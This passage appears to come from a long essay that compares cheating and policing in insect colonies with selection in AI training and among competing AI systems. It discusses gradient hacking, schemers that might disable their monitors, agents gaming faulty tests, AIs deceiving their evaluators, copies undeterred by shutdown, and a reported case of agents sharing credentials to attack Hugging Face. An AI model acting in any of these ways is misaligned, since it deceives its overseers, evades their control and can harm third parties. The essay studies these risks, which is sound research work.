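The direct evidence for suppression is better. Honey bees eat nearly all the eggs that ordinary workers lay, and *P. punctatus* colonies turn away more than 90% of the cheaters that researchers introduce. But suppression at the nest entrance only stops cheaters that come from elsewhere. A new mutant starts life inside the nest and has the colony's own smell, and the clonal raider ants did not attack their mutants.

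The main obstacle for such a mutant is probably the fate of its own colony. If it stays rare it gains little, and if it becomes common the colony fails, so its lineage lasts only if some members reach other colonies first. Cheaters could arise and die out often without anyone noticing, because a lineage that dies with its first colony leaves nothing to sample. The known cheaters are the ones that spread to other colonies, and they may make cheating look both rarer and more successful than it is. Breeding many clonal colonies in the laboratory and sequencing any unusual ants would give a better estimate of how often new cheaters arise, since well-fed colonies can survive long enough for researchers to find the cheaters.

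## What in AI training corresponds to workers, queens and colonies

Selfish tendencies spread in insect colonies through workers' sons and cheaters' daughters. Extending the comparison to AI requires specifying what varies, what the next generation inherits, who controls copying, and whether members of a group gain at each other's expense. At least four things in AI development could correspond to the members of a colony, and the answers differ for each.

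| Candidate | What varies | What the next generation inherits | Who controls copying | Competition within the group | Closest biological condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components inside one network | Their weights, though each has only one version at a time | The whole network's adjusted weights | The training algorithm, which developers set up | For influence over the output, but not for descendants | Cells of one body, or workers with no offspring |
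| Copies of one model | Instructions, conversations and chance, but not weights | Nothing from a single copy, unless developers train on what it did | Whoever holds the weights | None for descendants | A colony of clones |
| Agents whose prompts or memories spread when they succeed | Written instructions and notes | The successful agents' text | Developers, or the agents if they can write to a shared memory | Yes | A colony whose workers can reproduce |
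| Rival models in a market | Weights, training data and design | Designs, data and sometimes weights | Companies, influenced by customers and the law | Yes, for customers and computing power | Separate colonies, or breeds that a farmer selects |

### The four candidates

A neural network contains a huge number of adjustable values, called weights. A circuit is a group of weights that do one job together, such as recognising an open bracket in computer code. Circuits differ as a liver differs from a heart, but the network has only one version of each circuit, and no circuit leaves more descendants than another when training changes the network.

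A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, all with the same weights. In reinforcement learning, copies attempt tasks, a scoring system gives each attempt a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded actions more likely. Copies with the new weights then replace all the old ones, regardless of how they scored. The stored weights are therefore the closest thing to a queen, and the copies resemble the sterile workers in Twyman and Gardner's model. They are as closely related to this queen as possible, because they carry exactly the weights that training adjusts.

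Copies of a model can still work against each other. Two copies negotiating for different customers may each try to get the better price, but winning doesn't give either one more descendants. If a customer trains one copy further, its weights change and it can start a separate line, like a mutant in a clonal ant colony, but that line spreads only if people keep copying it.

Conflict between members is much easier to produce among agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) when successful agents' notes replace those of others. Suppose a company has several teams of repair agents, and every night it overwrites the notes of each team's worst agent with those of its best. A note to take the easy jobs first would raise the score of the agent that held it and lower its teammates' scores, so the note would spread through every team even though the teams would complete no more repairs.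 If the company instead copied all the notes of the best team, agents would gain no advantage by taking easy jobs from teammates. Muir scored hens by the cage to remove the same kind of advantage.

Developers can also copy weights from one agent to another. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) describes methods in which several agents learn separately and a clone of a strong agent occasionally replaces a weaker one. These agents do have separate lines of descent, and one line can grow by displacing another.

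Agents that write to a shared memory are most like worker insects that lay eggs, because they do some of the copying themselves. A note with an instruction for every reader to copy it into new files could spread without improving the agents' work.

Rival models are more like separate colonies. A company withdraws a model that too few customers use and builds the next one partly from the designs and data of those that sold well. The models do not reproduce themselves, so this process is closer to a farmer choosing which animals to breed than to competition between wild colonies. Where a company has published a model's weights, though, anyone with suitable computers can copy it, so no single party controls the selection.

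Developers who want a group of agents to act as one may not be able to do it the way ants did. In a major evolutionary transition, units that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit that selection acts on. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that the parts tend to become simpler afterward, which makes them easier to control. Pharaoh ant workers, which have lost their ovaries, are an extreme case. Developers usually want more capable agents, so they have a reason to avoid this simplification.

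### How gradient descent differs from selection

Gradient descent is the standard method of training a neural network. A number called the loss measures how badly the network performs on training examples. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. These slopes make up the gradient. Every weight then changes at once:

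new weight = old weight − step size × slope.

Selection also changes traits in proportion to a slope. Frank derives both selection and gradient descent from the Price equation, writing the main part of the change as **Mf**. In a population, **f** describes how fitness rises with each trait and **M** describes how much the traits vary. If a trait does not vary, selection cannot change it, however useful the change would be. As the population shrinks towards a single point, the slopes in **f** become an ordinary gradient, and **M** has to come from something other than variation. In the simplest form of gradient descent, **M** is the step size the developer chose.

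Gradient descent can thus improve a network that has no rivals. It also leaves nothing for within-group selection to act on, because each weight has exactly one successor. Guttenberg, Virgo and Penn (2018), in *On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks*, describe backpropagation as playing the role of group selection, since it makes individual weights behave collectively. The comparison is good as long as "group selection" means selection with no competition inside the group, a condition seldom met in real colonies.

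When mutations are tiny, a simple procedure that mutates a network and keeps the better version follows the gradient on average, so gradient descent can look like a faster kind of natural selection. The demonstrations of this match cover only cases where fitness depends solely on a network's own weights and no part reproduces at the whole's expense. They therefore give no reason to expect a network to contain conflicts like those in an insect colony.

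Selection also differs from gradient descent when mutations are larger. *Gradient descent is not just more efficient genetic algorithms* describes a hypothetical network with two identical modules and a third part that ruins the output whenever the two disagree. Gradient descent can change both modules together, but a random mutation will almost never change both in the same way, so selection rejects nearly every change to either.

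A toy version has two numbers in place of the modules, *u* and *v*, which both start at 1. The loss is

((*u* + *v*)/2 − 3)² + 100(*u* − *v*)².

The first part is lowest when the average is 3, and the second penalises any difference between the numbers.

| Change | *u* | *v* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| A mutation in *u* alone | 1.2 | 1 | 7.61 |
| One step of gradient descent | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.24 |

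The penalty does not affect the gradient where *u* and *v* are equal, because its slope there is zero. The slope of the loss with respect to each number is −2, so a step size of 0.1 raises both to 1.2. The mutation fails because it changes *u* by enough that the penalty outweighs the gain. Raising *u* by less than about 0.02 would have lowered the loss, which is why the two processes agree when mutations are tiny.

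### Gradient hacking and selfish genes

Parts of an animal can have separate lines of descent even though its cells are clones. An animal usually carries two versions of each gene, and each version has an even chance of entering a given sperm or egg. Some genes break this rule. In mice, a set of linked genes called the t haplotype disables sperm that lack it, so it reaches more than half of a male's offspring without making the mice any fitter.

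Some AI researchers have compared such selfish genes to gradient hacking, in which a model, or some part of one, influences its own training updates to protect or strengthen its goals. The comparison is seriously flawed for parts of a model, because the t haplotype spreads by displacing the other version of the same genes, and a circuit has no second version to displace. A circuit could at most resist change or gain more influence over the model's output.

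It would be hard for part of a network even to resist being changed by training. *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, considers a circuit that makes another part of the network produce wrong outputs for the circuit's own purposes. Every weight involved would contribute to the loss, so training would change all of them at once. Training would alter the circuit's internal workings, its inputs, its connections to the other part, that part's sensitivity to it, and the effect of the wrong outputs on the final answer, none of which the circuit can shield.

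Being useful at other times would not protect a circuit either, because each update depends on how the weights affect the loss now, not on whether the circuit lowered it earlier. Making the network fail if training altered the circuit would not work, for the same reason that the penalty failed to protect *u* and *v*. Conjecture contrasts this with genetic algorithms, which mutate candidate solutions and keep the better ones. Genetic algorithms accept any change that lowers the loss overall, so a harmful part can survive if another part compensates for it.

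The argument is about an idealised form of gradient descent, and Conjecture lists several ways real training differs. Developers cap very large gradients, average gradients over batches of examples, and sometimes use components that block gradients altogether. In some regions the gradients are also a poor guide, and a circuit there might last for a whole training run. Conjecture expects that developers can spot most of these weaknesses, but a circuit that raised the loss on some examples in a batch and lowered it on others would be hard to detect. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, also differs from the ideal because it combines the current gradient with a record of earlier ones, though it isn't obvious how a circuit could exploit this.

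There is little practical evidence, but it supports the sceptics. Conjecture's view comes partly from failed attempts to construct small gradient hackers by hand. The research group EleutherAI tried the same thing, and its *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* reports no good examples and no proof that none can exist.

Reinforcement learning gives a model a more plausible way to influence its training, because the model's actions help determine the data it is trained on. Suppose a model could earn more reward by cheating on a test but never tries to. Training cannot reward an action that never occurs, so the tendency not to cheat may survive. A model could preserve a harmful tendency in the same way, by never trying the better-rewarded alternative. In either case the model acts as a whole, so the conflict is with its developers, whereas a selfish gene's conflict is with the rest of the animal.

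### The behavioral selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) analyse this conflict between a model and its developers in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They call any computation that influences an AI's actions a cognitive pattern, which has more influence the more those actions depend on it. Training tends to strengthen patterns that lead to rewarded behaviour. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will bring about some result, and it need not involve feelings or long-term plans. One of their examples is a motivation for code to have a closing bracket after an opening one.

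One example is a coding agent that earns reward for the tests its code passes and for its score from a reward model, a second AI system that grades its work. Suppose that five of 100 tests contain mistakes, so correct code fails them. An agent motivated to write correct code passes 95 tests. An agent motivated to pass tests can pass all 100 by writing faulty code wherever a faulty test requires it. Training then favours the second motivation, although the developers wanted the first.

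Three kinds of motivation could earn the highest possible reward in this setting:

- Fitness-seekers pursue reward itself, or something closely tied to being selected, such as influence over how the AI will behave after training.
- Schemers have a long-term goal and perform well in training so that they will be in a position to pursue it later.
- Kludges combine several narrow motivations, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model.

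Only fitness-seekers pursue their own selection for its own sake. Schemers pursue it as a means to some other goal, which could be anything from making paperclips to protecting animals. A kludge may have no goal about itself. So an AI can be good at getting selected without being selfish. A pattern that makes an AI honest can persist because people reward honesty, just as genes for self-sacrifice persist in worker ants.

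The three kinds can behave identically in training, so watching an AI there would not reveal which one it has. Watching honey bee workers while their queen is alive has the same limitation. Mallen (2026), in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, argues that the difference matters once people start using the AI. To gain power, a schemer might disable the system that monitors it if given the chance, while a kludge that cares about passing tests would usually have no reason to.

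Training also won't necessarily produce the motivation that earns the most reward. Models start with habits learned from imitating text, and Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without trying some of the ways to cheat. Simple motivations may also be easier to learn than complicated ones. Mallen and Shlegeris compare their account to Bayesian inference, in which evidence updates an initial set of probabilities. High reward makes a motivation more likely, but a motivation that was very unlikely at the start may remain less likely than one that earns slightly less reward.

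Developers also test models and retrain or reject those that behave badly. In one kind of test, they truthfully offer the AI high reward for doing something harmful. An AI that seeks only reward accepts and so reveals its motivation, while one that seeks lasting influence declines because accepting would lead the developers to change it. Testing may therefore remove the most obvious unwanted motivations but leave some that are harder to find, much as the eggs of anarchistic honey bees partly escape policing.

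The behavioral selection model predicts that an AI as a whole may pursue something its developers did not intend. It does not predict that parts of the AI will rebel against the rest, since patterns gain influence only through the reward the whole AI earns. Similarly, a bee colony with no internal conflict could make less honey than its keeper would like, because natural selection acts on the colony's reproduction.

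Mallen says the original model leaves out an AI's reflection on its own motivations and the spread of ideas among AIs, both of which could be major influences. He expects motivations to change during use, especially as AIs gain better memory and ways to communicate. If he is right, agents that share notes will become a better comparison for insect colonies than the circuits of a single network.

### Who benefits from the help

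Unlike the relatives a worker helps, the people an AI helps do not share its weights or ancestry, so *r* is zero in Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*. The benefit to people, however large, would not by itself make the tendency to help them more common.

Training gets around this by having people, or systems they set up, reward help. If helping reduces a tendency's influence by *c* and the resulting reward increases it by *s*, the tendency spreads when

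*s* > *c*.

The benefit to people, *b*, does not appear in this condition, so it matters only if it affects the reward. For example, an accurate answer might be worth 3 to a user and earn a reward of 1, while a flattering answer harms the user by 1 but earns a reward of 2. If the answers are otherwise equal, training favours the flattering one. A worker's help is tied more directly to its effects, because her genes spread only if her relatives actually have more offspring.

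Darwin's cattle breeder is a better comparison for AI training than a queen. The slaughtered animal was not related to the breeder and gained nothing from having good meat. Selection by a breeder can still produce animals that serve an unrelated species, provided the breeder judges the trait correctly and keeps control of reproduction.

If a tendency to help people earns more reward than the alternatives, it is not altruistic in the biological sense, because it gains influence by helping. It may still be what people want. The biological definition doesn't determine whether the AI would keep helping once the rewards stopped.

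### Minds that sacrifice themselves for their copies

Relatedness could matter much more if the beneficiaries were other copies of the same AI. Shulman (2010) explored this for emulations, hypothetical software models of human brains that could do almost any mental work, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. He defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for their shared aims.

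A superorganism of emulations could be extremely productive. It could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. It could also teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Its members would accept deletion, which emulations that cared mainly about their own survival would resist.

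Emulations might accept it for several reasons, none of which requires them to calculate genetic relatedness. Some people think psychological continuity is what matters in survival, so losing a copy made last night may seem no worse to them than forgetting an evening. Others might give up their lives for a cause, as soldiers do. An emulation that cared equally about two future copies of itself would also want the copies to care about each other, so it might train them to do so.

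Shulman then describes how competition could make superorganisms common. Because emulations are cheap to copy, their wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of their computers. A line of emulations with even a modest productivity advantage could outbid the others for computing power, and self-concerned emulations could no longer afford to run. Countries that banned superorganisms might fall behind those that allowed them.

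The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that people already coordinate without sharing all their values, and that emulations could do the same through contracts, property and trade. For example, before a copy existed, its predecessor could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and stop running when it could no longer pay. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from other groups, and applying the same rights among copies would cost little more.

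Hanson also thinks shared values are hard to maintain. A large mind's values may not be separable from the rest of it, and copies that adapt to different jobs may come to value different things. Replacing them all with fresh copies of one original would prevent this but discard what they had learned. In nature and in human organisations, loyalty tends to be strongest in small groups. Hanson therefore expects copies with the same training to coordinate somewhat better than people do, but sees no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation.

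Hanson's objection about cost seems weaker for AI models that start each task from the same weights and keep no memories, since they have little chance to diverge. It is stronger for agents that learn over months. Contracts have a weakness too, because a copy may stop wanting to honour terms its predecessor accepted. Someone then has to enforce the agreement, and the copy's good behaviour may depend on that enforcement.

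Even if copies would be as devoted as Shulman thinks, they would be devoted to the group's aims, which may have nothing to do with human welfare. He notes that identical, trusted copies could staff a police force that upheld a liberal constitution or one that maintained a permanent dictatorship. In his war example, a superorganism might launch a first strike even if retaliation would destroy 90 per cent of its members, because it could replace them. Self-concerned individuals would have a strong reason not to attack. The ant that bursts her body over an enemy is more dangerous to that enemy because she is selfless towards her colony. AI copies that cared nothing for their own survival could be hard to deter by threatening to shut them down.

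Shulman also saw possible benefits. Superorganisms might enforce agreements that prevented destructive competition, and people could try to give the earliest emulations benevolent values. But the benevolence would have to come from that choice of values, because an emulation can be willing to die for its copies without being benevolent.

### The case for optimism

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller's case for biomimetic alignment starts from the relation between genes and brains. Genes are far slower and simpler than the brains they help to build, just as people may be far slower and simpler than future AI. Yet most animals' brains guide them to survive and reproduce through many specific tendencies, such as fears, food preferences and parental care, without the animals needing to understand genes. Miller suggests that AI may likewise need different solutions for different dangers instead of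 one master goal.

He is cautious about the prospects because the animals alive today are the successes. Countless others left no descendants because their preferences led them to avoid mates or approach predators. People cannot risk failing that often with powerful AI. But the number of failures is weak evidence of how hard the problem would be for an engineer, since evolution solves easy problems by trial and error too.

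Some people in online debates make the bolder claim that evolution roughly solved alignment by making relatives care about each other. On this view, researchers could work out how brains produce altruism and build the same mechanism into AI, as the Wright brothers learned from how birds turn in flight without repeating bird evolution. The AI might then aim to increase people's ability to achieve their own goals, whatever those are.

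"Roughly solved" is generous for insects, since relatedness limited honey bee workers' altruism as well as making it possible.

The stronger part of the claim is that a mechanism for caring can work without the relatedness that led it to evolve. Ant workers raise the young of parasitic species that take over their nests, because they respond to cues such as smell and cannot detect shared genes directly. So it should be possible, in principle, to build an agent that cares for beings unrelated to it. Among ants, selection favours hosts that resist the parasites, because hosts that raise parasites leave fewer offspring of their own. A circuit that makes an AI care for people has no such disadvantage, and training can strengthen it as long as people reward the care and control which models are copied.

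## Whether selection among AI systems favours selfish ones

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition will probably make people lose much of their control over the copying of AI systems, and that selfish systems will then spread. Much of the later debate responds to his paper.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent propagate its own information, often at others' expense. The agent needs no selfish intention. By this definition, he writes, an AI that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly. His argument has seven steps:

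1. There will be many AI agents, and they will differ from one another.
2. New agents will resemble earlier ones.
3. Some kinds of agent will spread more than others.
4. So natural selection will act on AI agents.
5. Competition between companies and between countries will weaken human control over which agents spread.
6. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour, and the conditions under which it favours altruism will not hold between AI and humans.
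7. So the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

Premises 1 to 3 are the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection, and Hendrycks thinks AI will easily meet them. Companies, armies and individuals want agents for different jobs. Developers reuse designs and training data, so new systems resemble old ones even when training starts from scratch. People adopt some agents more than others. An agent might spread because it is useful, or because it only appears useful, is hard to switch off, or is good at gaining resources.

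For premise 5, Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught. The less restricted agent has more options and will sometimes earn more, so other companies copy it. Companies also save money by checking their agents less, and those that keep checking fall behind. He sees a similar trend in the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect, but developers only partly understand what today's systems have learned.

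Premise 6 rests on a review of how altruism evolves. Kin selection will not protect people, because AI systems are not our relatives. Hendrycks points out that we are far more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that AI systems will have much more in common with each other than with us, so if kin selection affects them at all, it should make them favour each other. He states Hamilton's rule backwards, saying that the ratio of cost to benefit must exceed relatedness, but his conclusion also follows from the correct version, because the relatedness between AI systems and people is zero.

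Group selection would not protect people either if they added nothing to a group of AI systems, since groups without people would then do better. Reciprocity would last only while people had something to offer in return. Hendrycks compares our position to that of ravens, with which people rarely cooperate. He also doubts that intelligent systems would become moral by reasoning. Even if they discovered moral truths, those truths might not favour humans, and the systems might not act on them.

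The point about kinship is correct, but Darwin's cattle breeder did not need to be related to his animals as long as he controlled their reproduction. Premise 6 therefore depends on premise 5, and most of Hendrycks's critics focus on whether people will keep control.

### Domesticated AI

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. They object that these conditions are minimal, and that a process can meet them and still have little in common with the evolution of wild animals. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations along several dimensions, such as how accurately traits are inherited and how much an individual's success depends on its own features.

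AI development differs from typical natural selection in several of these respects. Most animals inherit their genes from one or two parents, but AI developers borrow ideas from all their rivals, so the lines of descent mix. Developers also make large changes at once and can partly predict the results, whereas mutations are mostly small and occur without regard to their effects. Boudry and Friederich consider this direction by intelligent agents the most important difference, one that makes AI development more like breeding domestic animals.

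Breeders can select for docility and obedience. Genes for docility are "selfish" only in the technical sense that also applies to genes for self-sacrifice in ants, and the animals that carry them need not be selfish. Fierce competition does not by itself produce selfishness either. Muir's hens survived far better in shared cages after a few generations of strong selection, because he had selected whole families. According to Human Progress, a website that also publishes the domestication argument, companies want friendly, safe systems and rush to fix a chatbot that encourages suicide.

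Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI could become very dangerous if it "went feral", meaning it reproduced without human supervision. They set aside another route to the same danger, in which an AI with almost any goal might have reasons to preserve itself and gather resources because both would help it reach that goal. This could happen without any selection for selfishness, so their reply to Hendrycks would not rule it out.

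### Breeding and open ecosystems

In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that "evolvable AI" could cause a new major transition in evolution. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry describes Müller as a biologist who studies virus evolution, Steels as the founder of an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Szathmáry as co-author of a well-known book on major transitions.

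Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that evolvable AI could become risky long before it reached human-level intelligence. They distinguish two ways AI might evolve. In the breeder scenario, people choose which variants to develop further. In the ecosystem scenario, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes it, variants compete, recombine and spread with little oversight, and the most successful are those best at persisting and spreading.

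Under this distinction, much of the dispute becomes a factual question about who controls copying. A company that runs a model only on its own computers controls its copying, as a breeder does. If the company publishes the model's weights, other people can copy it too, and the situation is closer to an ecosystem. A program that copied itself onto other people's computers without permission would be feral in Boudry and Friederich's sense.

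Boudry replied in May 2026 with an essay in Quillette, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. He agrees that the debate needs more evolutionary thinking and less attention to the threshold of human-level intelligence. But he argues that selection alone does not imply selfishness or danger, because the outcome depends on what the selection favours and who controls it. In July he published a letter in the *Proceedings*, "Domesticated, Not Feral: Why Evolvable AI Is Not Yet a Darwinian Threat". The three scientists answered that the threat was "too grave to be left to intuition".

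Both sides regard AI that reproduces outside human control as dangerous, so they disagree less than these titles suggest. They differ on how much people's current control over AI should reassure us.

One incident in 2026 had some features of an open ecosystem. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) discusses reports of OpenAI agents attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents set up a message board, where they shared credentials and methods of attack. Later agents accepted an earlier one's mistaken account of how their task was scored, and one agent organised hundreds of others. Text and ideas spread among the agents, but the reports do not suggest that any agent made a full copy of itself. Some agents resisted, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" and decided not to take part.

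### Machines that make too many copies of themselves

People who control reproduction can still fail to get what they want if they cannot see exactly what they are selecting. The economists Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes show this with a model of a market economy in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Each machine in the model can produce either new machines or consumption goods for people. Its software contains a number, *h*, that sets how many copies of itself it makes before switching to consumption goods. Each machine needs one replacement, so the efficient value of *h* is 1. People own the firms and decide how much electricity to give each machine. Small copying errors occasionally change *h*.

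If buyers can read the software perfectly, the efficient economy can be stable. The price of machines with *h* above 1 can fall to zero, so firms no longer gain from making them and give them less electricity. If buyers can't tell machines apart, a machine with *h* = 1.1 gets as much electricity as any other, and its line grows by 10 per cent per generation. This growth stops only when there are so many machines that each has just enough electricity to replace itself, and by then the economy makes nothing for people.

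Ely and Szentes's main result concerns buyers who see an imperfect signal, equal to the number of copies a machine made plus a random error of at most *a*. Suppose that buyers scrap all the copies whenever the signal is above 1 + *a*, which no normal machine could produce. In each generation, a deviant line is then multiplied by

*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*),

where *G*(*x*) is the probability that the error is below *x*. The table shows what happens if *a* is 0.1 and errors become steadily rarer as they approach that limit.

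| Copies per machine (*h*) | Chance of escaping detection | Growth factor per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 99.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.02 | 98% | 0.9996 |
| 1.05 | 87.5% | 0.92 |

Buyers eliminate the machines that deviate most, but a machine still gains from a small enough deviation. As *h* approaches 1, the machine's advantage shrinks in proportion to the deviation, but its risk of detection shrinks faster. Better monitoring only reduces the size of the deviation that can spread. Ely and Szentes conclude that unless transparency is perfect, the only stable outcome is an economy that makes only machines.

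This conclusion depends on Ely and Szentes's assumption that the probability of errors changes smoothly and falls to zero at the limit. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the machine with *h* = 1.01 about 5 per cent of the time, and its line would shrink by 4 per cent per generation. The proof also does not establish how quickly such a line would spread. At a growth factor of 1.005, a line that began as a millionth of the population would need about 2,800 generations to become as common as the normal machines. In practice people could reinstall trusted software during that time, but in the model every machine loads its own software onto the machines it makes.

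The machines in this model are selfish only in that their software makes them spend resources on copies of themselves instead of on people, even though they have no desire to reproduce. The copies inherit the same software.

### When deception adds to success

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI systems that design their own successors. People decide how much computing power each system's successors receive, and this amount is the system's fitness. Since a system may design something very unlike itself, fitness need not rise over time, and every generation could even design a worse one.

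Harris proves that fitness rises to the highest level the systems can reach if fitness also has an upper limit and every system has some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy that only reproduces itself. Locked copies preserve whatever success earlier systems have achieved.

Harris then treats fitness as the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate the systems. Suppose capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 3. A fully capable honest system has a fitness of 10, while an equally capable, fully deceptive one has 13. If both reproduce unchanged from equal numbers, the deceptive line is about 14 times as large as the honest one after ten generations. In the long run, nearly all systems are as capable and as deceptive as they can be.

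Harris assumes that deception increases fitness on average. If people caught deception often enough to reverse this, the same proof would imply that selection minimises deception. He also assumes that capability and deception are inherited independently, and that deception adds the same amount to fitness however capable the system is. Given these assumptions, the informative result is that selection for capability does not gradually remove deception, because a system that is already as useful as possible still gains by deceiving its evaluators.

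Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgment. Systems could still exploit mistakes in the tests, but they would no longer gain by fooling people.

Both models pose a problem for the domestication argument, because the AI systems in them are not feral. People buy the machines or allocate the computing power, but they judge the systems by imperfect signals, so unwanted traits spread. However, the models show only what would follow if deceptive variants, or ones that make too many copies of themselves, arose and were hard enough to judge. They don't show that AI systems actually have these traits.

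### Charging agents for every word

Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao gave a 2026 article in *Philosophy of Science* the title "Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous". An experiment from the same year supports the idea that evolving AI can fail people without exploiting other agents. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave populations of 20 language-model agents arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers, such as

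(60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the written instructions a model receives before its task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, agents paid no penalty for wrong answers but paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote.

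Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. The experimenters replaced each one with a new agent, whose prompt was a reworded version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. For comparison, they ran a neutral condition in which they removed two agents at random each round and also chose at random which agents' prompts to reword. Each condition had ten runs of 25 rounds.

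| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

An agent broke even with 80 per cent of its answers right in the market with fines, and at 100 tokens per answer in the market with charges. An agent that used 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. In the last round the average agent used 160 tokens and was still losing money, but at that rate it could survive for 16 rounds.

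Accuracy fell because models do arithmetic better when they write out their working. Accuracy and token use were strongly correlated (0.82) across all 1,751 agents, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. Some surviving prompts contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every agent at the end descended from the same founding agent.

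The agents could not have planned any of this, because they had no memory, no feedback and no access to the payment rules. The model that reworded the prompts had no access to the rules either.

The neutral condition matters because rewording might change the agents even without selection. Accuracy and token use both rose in that condition, though neither rise was statistically significant. Pilgrim and colleagues compared the final rounds of the markets with the neutral condition and attributed three of the four changes to selection. The fourth, the rise in token use in the market with fines, could have come from the rewording.

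Pilgrim and colleagues built the conflict between cost and accuracy into the experiment. They chose arithmetic because they already knew that written working helps, and they paid for wrong answers. A customer who checked the answers would have quickly removed the agents that skipped the written working. They found that copying profitable prompts was enough to produce such agents within 25 rounds.

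These agents fit Hendrycks's broad definition of selfishness, because their prompts spread at the customers' expense. But the agents did not interact, so none took anything from another the way a cheating ant does. They are more like a crop that lost its flavour when a farmer bred it for yield.

### Farms that share their beer

Chassang, an economist at Princeton, studied agents that do interact. In his experiment, 100 agents run farms, half of which grow barley and half hops. Each agent has a constitution, a list of up to ten written principles that it can edit and that also serves as its only memory. An OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, makes every decision by reading the constitution. Each of the 100 rounds has five steps:

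1. Each agent chooses which of two seeds to plant.
2. Each barley farm meets a hops farm. The agents read each other's constitutions and decide whether to trade. They can make beer only if both agree.
3. Each agent divides its beer between people, who drink it, and the expansion of its farm.
4. Each agent revises its constitution, mainly to record what it has learned, such as which seeds give the best yield.
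5. Forty farms close, and existing farms win the replacements with a probability proportional to the beer they invested in expansion. A new farm inherits the winner's constitution.

Chassang compared four starting constitutions. The altruists' constitution required them to return at least half their beer to people. Enforcers had the same rule and also refused to trade with anyone who did not promise people at least 40 per cent. Norm enforcers also refused partners who did not restrict their own trade in the same way. Conditional enforcers, which Chassang calls pragmatic, applied all these restrictions only if farms had returned more than 40 per cent of their beer in the previous round. Otherwise, they accepted any partner that returned something. They also returned only 30 per cent when their partner had not promised to share.

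The alignment share is the beer that people received as a percentage of all the beer produced over the 100 rounds. These are averages over ten runs:

| Starting constitution | Alignment share | Beer to people | Beer produced | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcers | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcers | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
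| Conditional enforcers | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Norm enforcers gave people a larger share of the beer than ordinary enforcers did, but they refused so many trades that people got about the same amount.

Sharing declined in every group. In the first three groups, people received about 6 per cent of the beer over the last 20 rounds. The conditional enforcers did better than the other enforcers throughout, but their share also fell. Few constitutions became openly selfish. More often, an agent weakened its promise to people, added conditions to it, or replaced it with notes about seeds and growth.

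### Why enforcement slowed the decline

An agent that gives away half its beer has half as much to invest as one that keeps everything, so it wins half as many new farms. Among altruists, nothing offsets this disadvantage, but enforcers reduce it by refusing to trade with selfish agents, which cannot make beer alone.

But when everyone shares, enforcers never meet anyone they need to refuse, so an agent that loses its enforcement rule is no worse off. Once a few selfish agents appear, it does better than the enforcers because it can trade with the selfish ones. As these tolerant agents become more common, selfish agents find more partners. Chassang proves that adding another level of enforcement cannot solve this problem, because agents can always drop the highest level without losing anything.

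Norm enforcers avoid this by refusing to trade with anyone who has dropped any part of the rule. In Chassang's mathematical model, a large population of them can resist any rare deviation. It can't resist a large group of selfish agents. If selfish agents make up a share *u* of the population and norm enforcers trade only with each other, a selfish agent finds a partner with probability *u* and invests all its beer. A norm enforcer finds one with probability 1 − *u* and invests half. Selfish agents therefore spread faster if

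*u* > ½(1 − *u*),

which is true once they exceed a third of the population. Norm enforcers can take over from selfish agents only after reaching two thirds.

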